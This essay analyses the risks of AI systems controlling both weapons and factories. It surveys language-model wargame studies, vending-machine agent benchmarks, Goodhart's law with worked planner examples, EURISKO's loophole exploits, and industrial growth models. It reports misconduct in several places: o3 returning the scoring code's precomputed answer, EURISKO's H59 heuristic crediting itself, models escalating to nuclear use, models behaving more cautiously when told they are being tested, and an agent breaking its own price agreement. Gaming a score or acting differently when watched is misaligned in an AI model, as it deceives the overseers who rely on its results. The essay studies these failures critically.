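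A Go program should be easy to defend, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program has more skill than it needs. A military system has none of these advantages, but it can be kept secret. Wang and colleagues could train against KataGo for as long as they liked, which an enemy could not do against a secret weapon. It is doubtful how much protection secrecy gives, since an attack developed on one Go program worked on others. An enemy might practise on a similar system of its own, or on a public model from which the secret one was built.

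### Language models in command of simulated states

Unlike Go programs, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about war. Several research teams have put these models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed a nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model completed ten runs from each of three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 runs across the five models.

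In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run. These made up only 0.21% of its actions because each run contained hundreds. Llama-2-Chat averaged 0.4. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any of the three situations, while GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 per run. Escalation often came suddenly, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict it. All the models built up their armed forces, in a pattern that resembled an arms race.

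Those models are now obsolete, and the simulation was crude, with actions taking effect immediately. No humans played the same game for comparison. The researchers described their results as a proof of concept.

Newer models escalated far more in a different game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with seven crisis scenarios and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the available options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly.

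GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all of those it played against another model. Payne admits that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

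The games also included accidents, in which the simulation program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice. If a system habitually stops just short of disaster, a single accident can cause one.

This result may have come partly from the game rather than the models. Payne gave the players invented countries, a way to win, and in some scenarios a warning that the opportunity "may not come again". League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, instead let their AI players set their own aims. Playing two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended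 in nuclear strikes.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not know which difference kept the peace. Their explanation, that the objective matters more than the model's own tendencies, is still a hypothesis. If it is right, it offers little comfort here, because a government that gives a system joint authority over weapons and factories will certainly give it an objective too.

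Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, which is also the least like a war. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 multiple-choice questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the questions about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Actual use stayed below 2% for every model, and Claude never chose it.

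Below 2% seems impossible to square with Payne's 95%, but the two figures count different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns and so contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

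or 47%. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that repetition could account for a good part of the gap and that the design of Payne's game, or its particular models, accounts for the rest. A system with joint authority would make decisions continuously, so even a low rate per decision would not be reassuring.

The same study found that the models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This difference might reflect prejudice or a fair reading of how the two governments would behave, and the study's results don't show which.

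Multiple-choice questions leave out most of what a government does in a crisis, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. Jensen and colleagues also did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

Another difficulty with all these experiments is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Each model rated each scenario ten times with each of two versions of the prompt, for 12,800 judgements in all. One version began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence reduced the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell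 from 26.8 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factor most affected the ratings. The chance of winning had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. Few tests are so plainly identified to the model as tests, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. But if one sentence can have this effect, a good score in an obvious safety test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. Models also don't always act on their stated judgements. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often called an attack harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried it out in the test.

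Matlin (2026) concludes in *Position* that war games with language models are useful for exposing failures but cannot show that a system is safe. That seems right, because a model that launches missiles in a simulation for no good reason has a real weakness, while one that behaves well there might still fail in other conditions. None of these games tested joint authority over weapons and production, because none required the model to run a factory. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a nation that chose to strengthen its forces simply received an extra point of military capacity.

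### Language models in charge of businesses

Researchers have tested the production side separately, on a much smaller scale. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models run one simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices, for roughly two thousand messages per run. Some runs went very well, but every model had runs that collapsed, including the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A collapse typically began when the model misread its situation, for example by treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. The model then repeated itself or abandoned the business. The air defence system in the first section made the same kind of mistake when it treated the conclusion "hostile" as a fact, and a learned system can evidently make it without any rules.

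A model running a small real-world shop had similar problems in Project Vend, a trial by Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money because mistakes built up and customers exploited the discounts. The second phase went better, but it is unclear how much the newer model contributed, because the instructions, tools and roles had changed too. By August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), agents were making all the business decisions for seven real vending machines in company offices, while people helped with physical jobs such as restocking.

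Newer models can keep a simulated business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test lasting a full simulated year, which averages five runs per model and adds late deliveries and suppliers who try to take advantage. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August on a competition in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a year and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, a different kind of failure from losing track of deliveries.

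*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models play the suppliers in the Vending-Bench tests, so the same strategy can get different replies in different runs. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a more predictable economy, which allows a direct comparison between models and rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each had 180 days to run 20 simulated vending machines in factories, offices and other places. Each model started with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders took three days to reach a shared warehouse, each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan, and unsold food expired. Four of the five models did worse than a conventional set of rules for controlling stock.

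The models had trouble identifying which actions were possible, committed to the wrong amounts of stock, and often failed to improve their policy after poor results. Improving one measure did not reliably increase profit, because the cost of extra stock and visits could cancel the gain.

The simulation drew on sales records from 99 real machines and reproduced total sales in a later period to within 0.7%. However, its designers chose the profit margins and customers' price sensitivity themselves, and did not check the price responses against real behaviour. More importantly, stock control suits rules because it is an old and well-understood problem, and nothing in the simulated six months resembled a factory fire or a trade embargo. AutoVend shows that good rules can still beat most current models on familiar work, but not which would cope better with something new.

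### Whether training handles novelty better than rules

There is a strong case that learned systems handle unfamiliar conditions better than hand-written rules do. Rules such as XCON's needed constant rewriting to keep up with new products. The five models in AutoVend received a description of the task but no strategy, and one still did at least as well as rules designed for the job. A set of rules for stock control could not have played Payne's nuclear game at all.

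Current models can also give answers that aren't among the options they are offered. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers and suggested something else. Many of the suggestions combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as cooperating on arms control if the other side did too. A quarter of the answers advising China in this sample mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Thompson's automated system, by contrast, could do only what its specification provided for.

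A language model given the time, the direction and the strange readings from Thule might well suggest the moon as the cause. But accounts of the 1960 alarm are easy to find in the kind of text such models train on, so this would be little evidence that the model could handle the more important cases, which nobody has described yet.

A current model would therefore probably mishandle fewer unforeseen situations than a set of rules would, but the harm it does also depends on how many of its mistakes people notice in time. As an invented example, suppose both systems meet 100 new situations. The rules mishandle 60, but the results are so odd that operators catch 50, and ten mistakes get through. The model mishandles only 20, but each mistake comes with a sensible-sounding explanation, so operators catch five and 15 get through, and the more capable system does more damage.

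The comparison reverses if nobody has time to check. A system that must decide within minutes whether to launch missiles would make all 60 mistakes if it used rules and 20 if it used the learned model. Even 20 mistakes in 100 would be far too many for nuclear weapons, but the argument for a learned system is strongest for the fastest decisions, where a single error can also do the most harm.

Mistakes by a learned system are also harder to repair because engineers have no rule to correct. A model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Engineers can remove most of that variation by making it always choose its most likely answer, but that answer may still be wrong. They can retrain it on the case that went wrong, as Tseng and colleagues did with the Go programs, but they won't know whether it has learned the general lesson or only that example.

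An enemy would choose which situations a model faces, and would keep choosing the kind that had worked before. A model that correctly handles 80 out of 100 surprises that arise by chance may then face the kinds it gets wrong over and over.

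## What happens when the objective is too narrow

A system with accurate sensors and sound reasoning can also cause harm in a familiar situation. This can happen when it achieves the objective people gave it, but that objective leaves out something they care about.

This happens easily because what people want is usually hard to measure. A government that wants its country to be safe can't count safety, so it counts missiles delivered and targets destroyed, and hopes that safety will follow. Such a measurable stand-in is called a proxy. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control something. This idea is now known as Goodhart's law, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

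### Why the missing quantities go to extremes

Suppose that the true aim depends on *n* quantities, and the proxy on only the first *m* of them:

true aim = *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ, …, *x*ₙ)

proxy = *V*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ), with *m* < *n*

The quantities share a fixed budget, so *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = *B*. A planner that maximises *V* works out how much one more unit of each quantity would add to the proxy (∂*V*/∂*x*ᵢ) and moves resources to wherever they add most. For a quantity missing from the proxy, this figure is always zero, so the planner keeps taking from it until nothing is left, as long as an extra unit of something else would still raise the proxy.

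A quantity missing from the proxy can also go to the opposite extreme. If missiles launched from city centres were slightly more accurate, and the proxy left out the danger to residents, the planner would put every launcher in a city centre.

As an invented example, a planner divides 100 units of industrial capacity between arms factories (*w*), military operations (*s*) and civilian supplies such as food, medicine and electricity (*c*). Each unit in the arms factories delivers one weapon, and *s* units of operations destroy 10√*s* targets. The planner's score is the number of weapons delivered plus the number of targets destroyed:

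*V* = *w* + 10√*s*

The government also wants its people to eat, so its true aim is

*U* = *w* + 10√*s* + 16√*c*

The square roots mean that the first units do more good than later ones. Operations are worth 25 units under either formula, because beyond that point another unit adds more in the arms factories. The only question is how much the planner moves from civilian supplies to weapons:

| Civilian supplies | Arms factories | Operations | Planner's score | True value |
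|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11 | 25 | 61 | 189 |
| 36 | 39 | 25 | 89 | 185 |
| 16 | 59 | 25 | 109 | 173 |
| 4 | 71 | 25 | 121 | 153 |
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 125 | 125 |

Moving from the best plan for the country (top row) to the highest-scoring plan (bottom row) more than doubles the score but cuts the true value by a third. The formula understates this loss, because a country with no food at all would lose far more than a third of what it valued.

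Most of the damage comes from the last few units moved away from civilians. Moving the first 28 adds 28 points to the score and reduces true value by only 4, while moving the last four adds 4 points and reduces true value by 28. A cautious planner that stopped at the second row would do little harm, and its early results would make the score look like a good guide. A more powerful planner with the same objective would continue to the bottom row.

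A planner with a better model of the economy would not let supplies reach zero, because hungry workers make fewer weapons. It would feed workers as much as production required, but people who neither make nor use weapons would still add nothing to its score.

The proxy can be wrong in places as well as incomplete. Suppose a programming error counts every missile of one obscure type as a thousand missiles. A planner that compares ten plans will probably never come across a plan to build that type, but one that compares a million probably will, and it will then choose that plan because nothing else scores nearly as well.

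### The program that won a war game with loopholes

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, searched in this way. It was rule-based, but its rules were heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could invent new ones. It gave each heuristic a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 according to how useful the heuristic had been.

In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for Traveller, a science-fiction war game with a national tournament in the United States. Every player had an imaginary budget of one trillion credits. The rules filled more than 100 pages. According to *EURISKO* (1983), each ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, which made far too many combinations for anyone to check. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a sensible starting fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had run their own computer model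 and were convinced that the best possible fleet was about 20 very large ships.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and compared the winning side with the losing one. It then proposed general rules that might explain the result, tested them, and used those that passed to guide its next alterations. For example, it found that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and the worth of those guns fell from 500 to 100. According to Lenat, the process took 1,300 hours of computer time. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the eventual win and the program 40%.

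EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the enemy, with 20 ships, destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost about five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

The fleet also included a tiny ship so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. EURISKO had discovered the value of such a ship by accident, when the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that the winners could not destroy. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave the tiny ship in front, withdraw all the others for repairs, and restart the battle as many times as needed. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

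In another design, EURISKO exploited the rule for casualties. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could still fight as well as before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs, for instance, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament. Many of EURISKO's old designs were illegal, but its general heuristics still worked, especially one that favoured nearly extreme designs. It won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

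Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective in a way that its designers did not intend. Lenat admitted that most of the discoveries were loopholes in the game and had little to do with real naval design. This suited him because he wanted to win the tournament, but it would have been a serious failure if a navy had used the same simulator to plan real ships. Most of the human players stayed away from the loopholes because they designed fleets that would have made sense in a real war, but EURISKO had no such common sense to limit its designs.

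EURISKO also exploited a loophole in its own scoring. H59, one of the first heuristics it invented, soon had a worth of 999. When Lenat studied it, he could not at first see why. H59 did nothing but add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

EURISKO kept whatever had a high worth, so a heuristic that raised its own worth, as H59 did, was likely to survive once it had appeared, even without any desire for credit. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small section of the code where they could not change it.

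Far more capable systems take similar shortcuts, usually called reward hacking in learned systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thinks the rate was probably higher on the first set because o3 could see the code that calculated its score. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that instead.

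Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so its rates are a poor guide to systems in use now. The difference between the two sets of tasks is more informative. A weapons planner that could read and change the program that counts destroyed targets could raise its score by altering the count, which might be much easier than destroying targets. o3 also disowned such shortcuts when METR asked about them, so its behaviour did not come from misunderstanding the task.

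### Ukraine's points for confirmed strikes

People respond to a narrow score too, and Ukraine has given its soldiers one since August 2024. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, military units film their strikes and send the videos to Kyiv, where analysts check them and award points. Units spend the points on drones, ground robots and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that units ordered a billion dollars' worth of equipment in the shop's first year.

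The full list of values is secret, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), but many of them have become public. In January 2026 the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) gave the values below, and a price of 1.3 points for a basic attack drone:

| Confirmed result | Points | Basic drones this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
| Soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
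| Drone operator killed | 25 | 19 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 30 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |

Officials keep adjusting the list. In March 2026 they added snipers, army aviation and mobile air-defence crews, along with extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems. Since the latest change, on 4 December 2026, short-range air defence units earn five times as many points for shooting down one of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones as for shooting down an ordinary propeller-driven one.

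The point values seem to affect what units do. In 2025 the government raised the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, said this doubled the number of Russian soldiers killed in a single month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*. In September 2025 the government doubled the reward to 12 points. By March 2026 Ukraine was reporting more than 35,300 Russians killed or seriously wounded in a month, and Fedorov said the decision had "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

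These are official claims, and other things were changing too. The Independent reported that 18,000 Russians were killed or wounded under the scheme in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and mentioned the increase to 12 points. But the points went up only in September, so that change can't explain most of a rise over eleven months. Russia was also sending more small groups of infantry, which gave Ukrainian crews more soldiers to hit regardless of the points. The government raised the points partly for that reason, which makes cause and effect especially hard to separate.

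After the values changed in June 2025, the Russian war reporter Alexander Kharchenko warned of a hunt for Russian drone operators. He wrote that pressure on supply lines had fallen because the Ukrainians had redirected their efforts towards finding drone crews (Low, 2025). This is one man's impression of part of the front, but it is what we would expect from the formula when one kind of target earns more and the total effort stays the same.

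Some units also found ways to gain points without doing more damage to the enemy. A soldier told the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, much as H59 did, and deliberately struck vehicles that were already out of action. Even a useful strike earns nothing unless video confirms it, so units also have a reason to prefer targets that are easy to film.

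The biggest complaint is about strategy. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates the drone war at the front*, Ryan O'Leary, an American who commanded a company in Ukraine, argues that drones are "optimized for destroying infantry, not for changing sectors". He thinks crews chase infantry because those strikes look good on video and in the statistics, while Russian supplies move freely behind the front. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the problem was a lack of resources, according to Gusev. Both could be right, and neither shows how much the points contribute to the problem. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Washington Post that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war, though he saw Ukraine expanding its strikes further behind the front.

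The scheme has survived these problems partly because people run every stage. The cabinet agrees the point values, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. Analysts judge the videos, and commanders choose their own equipment. If infantry were closing in on a position, a commander could tell the crews to ignore the points and shoot at the attackers, without waiting for a new formula.

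A system in charge of both weapons and production would have only the formula to guide it, unless its designers added something else. It would also pursue the score more single-mindedly than a drone crew, which has its own reasons to care about approaching infantry.

### An industrial optimiser with wider powers

A narrow objective can work well for years and become dangerous when the system's job changes. In a 2012 interview about AI risk, Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, suggested that some of the danger would come from programs that start out with no independence. A company might build one to maximise something useful, such as production quality, cash flow or clicks on advertisements, and somebody might later extend it to general planning but keep the objective. Demski thought that such systems would be more likely to have strange values that were bad for people.

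Suppose the planner controls only the military's 36 units of capacity, and a civilian ministry controls the other 64. To get the highest score, the planner puts 25 units into operations and 11 into arms factories. This is also the best plan for the country, so the planner's narrow objective does no harm while it has only this much control. If the government then puts it in charge of all 100 units and changes nothing else, the planner takes the civilian share, which the government could not have predicted from years of excellent results in the smaller job.

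Demski did not think that a disaster of this kind was likely. Asked for the chance of human extinction from badly made AI, he multiplied rough probabilities for five conditions:

- the system has long-term goals of its own (0.1)
- nobody has socialised it (0.1)
- it works out how to use spare computers on the internet (0.9)
- its goal is very bad for humans (0.5)
- it has no equally capable rivals (0.1)

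The product is 0.00045, which Demski rounded up to about one in a thousand. He also doubted the method, because listing more conditions always makes a risk look smaller. The conditions may not be independent either.

His main reason for hope was that companies would sell the same technology for many different jobs. By the time any of these systems had existed long enough to consider taking over the world, there would be many others with different goals, and its best option would be to cooperate with people. This is more convincing for factory software than for weapons. A government does not sell its command system to other customers, and a rival government's system would hardly moderate its behavior. The estimate also covers only extinction, and a planner with an arsenal could cause a catastrophe without meeting all five conditions.

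Development has since partly followed the opposite order. Today's language models can already plan across many domains before companies give them an industrial objective, such as running a vending machine. Their training gives them some knowledge of what else people value, which Demski's factory program would have lacked. They don't always act on that knowledge when it conflicts with the objective. In the vending competition, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed.

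### Whether constraints or a richer objective would solve the problem

One remedy is to forbid the planner to cut civilian supplies below a limit. If the limit is 50 units, the planner settles at exactly 50. Its score is then 75, and the true value is about 188, against a maximum of 189. The designers get almost all of the benefit without knowing that the ideal figure is 64. A simple limit works very well when people have identified a danger and can measure it.

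Even with the limit, each unit taken from civilians would add one point to the planner's score, so it can gain by meeting the limit only on paper. If the rule counts tonnes of supplies, the planner can deliver potatoes instead of insulin. If lorries count as civilian goods, it can build lorries and lend them to the army. The Traveller organisers had the same problem in 1982, when the rules they wrote to close EURISKO's loopholes opened others.

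Limits also leave no margin, because the planner goes right up to them. A country that needs 50 units in summer and 60 in winter would run short every winter unless someone had set a seasonal limit.

The other remedy is to put the missing quantity into the objective. The designers could use the formula for the true aim, but they probably wouldn't know that the right weight for civilian supplies was 16. Suppose they guess 8. The planner then leaves 16 units for civilians, and the true value is 173, compared with 125 when civilians were left out. Even this bad guess avoids three-quarters of the loss, which is a strong argument for including everything that matters, even with very rough weights.

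Ukraine's list has developed in this direction. Taking a prisoner earns ten times as much as killing a soldier, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for captured Ukrainians. The higher reward also gives crews a reason to accept a surrender, which a count of the dead would not. The Lieber Institute says the videos could help prosecutors identify war crimes, but warns that rewards might affect how soldiers judge doubtful cases.

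However, designers can only include what they have thought of, and each quantity they add must be measured by another proxy. The planner might raise its measure of "civilian supplies" by filling warehouses that nobody can reach. Telling a language model to look after civilians would help, since it will know that they need insulin without a rule saying so. But o3 could recognise a shortcut as illegitimate and still take it.

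A government could also correct the objective as problems appear, as Ukraine does, provided that the system accepts the correction. Whether this works depends on how quickly the harm becomes visible. Russian infantry approaching a trench are visible at once. But if a country's warehouses held three months of food and a planner stopped producing it in January, the planner would score very well and nobody would go hungry until April. By then, the next harvest might be months away.

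## What control of factories adds to control of weapons

A system that controls only existing weapons can run out of them. If it has 1,000 missiles and mistakenly fires 50 a week, the attacks will end after 20 weeks, even if nobody has noticed the mistake. If the system also runs factories that make 50 missiles a week, the attacks could continue for as long as the materials last. If those factories could also build more factories, the system could fire more missiles each week.

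### Why a weapons planner would build factories first

Let *K* be the factory capacity and *W* the number of weapons. Each unit of capacity makes *q* units of output a year. The planner turns a share *u* of this output into new factories and the rest into weapons, so capacity and weapons grow each year at the rates

*K*′ = *quK*

*W*′ = *q*(1 − *u*)*K*

Suppose that *q* is 0.5, that capacity starts at 1 and that there are no weapons yet. The planner's only objective is to have as many weapons as possible after ten years. If it makes nothing but weapons, capacity stays at 1 and the total is 5 units. It can do much better by building only factories at first and then switching all of them to weapons:

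| Years spent building only factories | Capacity at the switch | Weapons after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 |
| 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 55 | 55 |
| 9 | 90 | 45 |

The best time to switch from building factories to building weapons is after eight years, two years before the deadline. One unit of output can become either one weapon or one unit of factory, which then makes half a weapon a year. A unit of factory will therefore make more than one weapon before the deadline only if more than two years remain. More generally, if a unit of factory makes *q* weapons a year, the switch should come 1/*q* years before the deadline.

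Nobody told this planner to expand industry, and it lacks the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking requires. It still takes over land, steel and electricity for eight years, because that leads to more weapons. An inspector who counted only weapons would find none until the ninth year.

If war came early, the country would not be defenceless for long. After five years, a planner that had made only weapons would have 2.5 units, and one that had built only factories would have none. But the second would have 12 times the first's capacity, and if it switched to making weapons immediately, it would overtake the first in less than six months.

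The planner's behavior depends heavily on how the deadline is set. If the objective were to have the most weapons "ten years from now" and the planner replanned every year, the deadline would always be ten years away, so the planner would build factories forever and never make a weapon.

The result also depends on how fast industry can grow. With *q* at 0.2, capacity can double every three and a half years, and a planner with a ten-year deadline can produce 2.7 units by expanding first, instead of 2 without expanding. With *q* at 0.1 or less, the same planner gains nothing by expanding first.

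### What slows real factories

Real factories wear out. If a tenth of the capacity in the model wore out each year, the best plan would produce about 22 units instead of 55. That is still far more than the roughly 3 units that making weapons from the start would produce.

New factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, put the minimum at six to nine months in China and at two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. If every new factory in the model takes *d* years to build, the fastest possible growth rate *r* satisfies

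*r* = *q* × e^(−*rd*)

With *q* at 0.5 and no delay, capacity doubles every 17 months. A one-year delay increases the doubling time to about two years, and a two-year delay to almost two and a half.

Another brake is that a shortage of one part can hold up the whole product. If each product needs *a*ᵢ units of part *i*, and suppliers make *s*ᵢ units of that part a year, then

maximum output = the smallest value of *s*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ

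Humanoid robots, for example, each need about six planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots, which is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Extra cameras or batteries would not raise that limit, but Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make 10 to 30 times as many reducers by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped, because the parts do not need the extreme precision of computer chips.

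By the same report's estimate, factories for ten million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them, which is fewer than one might expect. Finding people with the right skills could still be difficult in wartime, when the army wants them too. Current robots are poor replacements for many of these workers. The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* (2026) notes that Spot, a four-legged robot, runs for about 90 minutes before it needs recharging, while people in factories commonly work ten-hour shifts. The column also warns that companies often leave jobs to people because automating them would not be profitable. That would limit a weapons planner less, because it doesn't need to make a profit.

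Governments have raised production of particular weapons very quickly despite all this. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after several sudden increases in demand. A figure of 2 means that production doubled each year:

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 |
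| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 |
| Camera-guided attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

These rates are not estimates of *q*, because much of the wartime growth came from converting existing factories, such as car plants, and a country eventually runs out of factories to convert. But conversion is probably the more immediate danger from joint authority, because it does not require industry to reproduce itself. A system that could give orders to every factory in a country could start conversion without waiting for contracts or a parliamentary vote.

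### How fast an automated industry could double

Growth could be much faster if machines replaced the workers as well. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries in such an economy could grow together. The calculation used American data from 2017 on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one needs. Output would double about once a year if the industries reinvested everything they made, and every 20 months if half went to consumption.

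A doubling time of one year corresponds to a *q* of about 0.7, which is higher than the 0.5 in the example. Binder's technical account, *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, tests how much the doubling time depends on its assumptions. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and factories kept their present working hours, doubling would take a little over two years. Poorer ores would make only a small difference. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains. An economy that changed to solar or nuclear power would double in closer to two years than one.

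The first doubling would take much longer, because today's economy has few robots and makes mostly consumer goods and services. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that it would take about five years if the automated sector started with 13% of the economy's output, roughly the share that now goes into buildings and equipment. Machine tools would be scarce at first, because factories need them to make other machines. Binder expects electricity supply to grow slowly too, taking about four years to double and then two years to double again.

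All these estimates assume AI that can do any job a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to this. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the calculation estimates how fast a fully automated economy would grow, not whether anyone will build one.

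One reader of the technical account objected that computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because they are very complex to make and new plants take years to complete, however much money is available. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he had not studied them in detail and that his data might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger sector. This objection matters more for a system that relies on advanced AI than for one that makes artillery shells.

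Demand limits the growth of civilian production. If people wanted only a few more cars, nobody would have a reason to double the number of car factories every year. A weapons planner does not have this limit, because its objective rewards every additional weapon, even if nobody needs it.

Industrial output now takes decades to double, largely because there are too few workers to run many more factories. If it could grow no faster, the planner in the model would start making weapons on the first day. The strategy of building factories first therefore becomes a serious concern only when machines can do most of the work of building and running them.

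### How small changes in demand become large orders

Even with no plan to expand, a system can respond to small changes in demand by making far too many weapons, because of the bullwhip effect. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) define this effect as orders to suppliers varying more than sales to buyers, with the difference growing at each stage.

Suppose that soldiers use 100 missiles a week. A depot supplies them, an assembly plant supplies the depot, and a component maker supplies the plant with one set of parts per missile. Each of the three keeps enough stock for three weeks at the latest rate of demand, and deliveries are immediate. In the second week, the soldiers start using 110 missiles a week:

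| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
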